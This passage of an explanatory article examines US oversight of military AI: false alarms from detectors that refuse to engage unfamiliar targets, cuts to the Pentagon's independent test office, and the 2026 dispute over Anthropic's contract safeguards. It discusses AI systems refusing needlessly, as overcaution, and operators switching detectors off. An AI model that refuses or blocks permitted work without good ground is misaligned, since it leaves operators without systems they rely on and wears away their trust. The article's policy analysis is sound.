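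Even more sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar images can produce mostly false alarms when such images are rare. Suppose a detector flags 80% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones, and ten images in 1,000 are unfamiliar. It correctly flags eight images and wrongly flags about 50. Operators who see six needless refusals for every useful one may well switch it off. If the unit then moves into snow and all 1,000 images become unfamiliar, the detector lets 200 through. Without it, all 1,000 would get through, but if the recogniser is wrong about half of the 200, it still makes 100 mistakes.

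Refusing to engage isn't always safe either. A munition that recognises no target can crash in an empty field, but a ship may be lost if its defences don't fire at an unfamiliar missile. These numbers are invented, and public evidence from real weapons is scarce. Anyone who relies on refusal should have to test it, like the recogniser, in conditions its developers never saw.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

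The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation heads a Pentagon office that independently oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 after a series of testing scandals. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. DefenseScoop reports that it had 94 people before the cut, 82 of them civilians.

The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), the memo that ordered the cut, justifies it by citing an internal review. The review found redundant and non-essential work that the law didn't require and that hindered quick delivery of the best systems to the Pentagon's forces. Former senior officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, that the change could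 speed up fielding, but at the risk of losing independent oversight.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, sometimes in fields they didn't know. The staff also had trouble accessing test data for about two months. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), which opposes the cuts, quotes GAO figures showing that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and weapon programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173. The number of programmes per civilian post therefore rose from about two to nearly six.

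The directive still requires the armed services to test their own autonomous weapons, whether or not the office oversees them, but that testing now gets less independent scrutiny. Outsiders can see less of it too, since the office has taken its annual reports off its public website. In Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official says the reports were removed because adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from them. This danger is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon couldn't publish a shorter version.

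The Pentagon's Responsible AI office is also short of staff. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's Responsible AI plan were incomplete in April.

Meanwhile the pressure to field weapons has grown. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The project's leaders write, in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity. Combat is a realistic test against an adaptive enemy, but units in combat tend to record what a weapon hit, and may never learn about the tanks it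 missed or who was in a truck it hit. Testing in combat also means that a weapon with an error rate of 5% instead of 1% may kill the wrong people before anyone discovers the problem.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

AI companies can use their contracts to limit what the military does with their models, and in 2026 the Pentagon set out to remove those limits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Hegseth ordered in January that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was using, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance within the United States. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the Pentagon then blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk.

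The Pentagon holds that the law should be the only limit. GAO's October report on Responsible AI, *Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the January strategy calls for models without usage policies "that may limit lawful military applications". There is a reasonable case for this, since elected governments usually decide how their armed forces fight, and a company that makes shells has no veto over where they are fired. The official who responded to Bloomberg in June said, in a different context, that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If that is true, the dispute was mainly about future uses.

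But "lawful" is a weak standard for reliability, because the law of war requires feasible precautions without specifying an error rate or a number of trials. The directive comes closer to specifying these, but it is only a policy, which the Pentagon can waive and has been ordered to rewrite. A language model would also be harder to test than a recogniser, because its inputs can include almost any text or image, and nobody could list its conditions of use in 72 combinations.

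The June memorandum goes further by ordering the government to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how it uses their products, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) adds that nobody may, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the military depends on. This helps with testing, because a vendor can't make old results worthless by replacing the weights overnight. But a vendor who discovers a dangerous fault also needs permission before fixing it or withdrawing the model.
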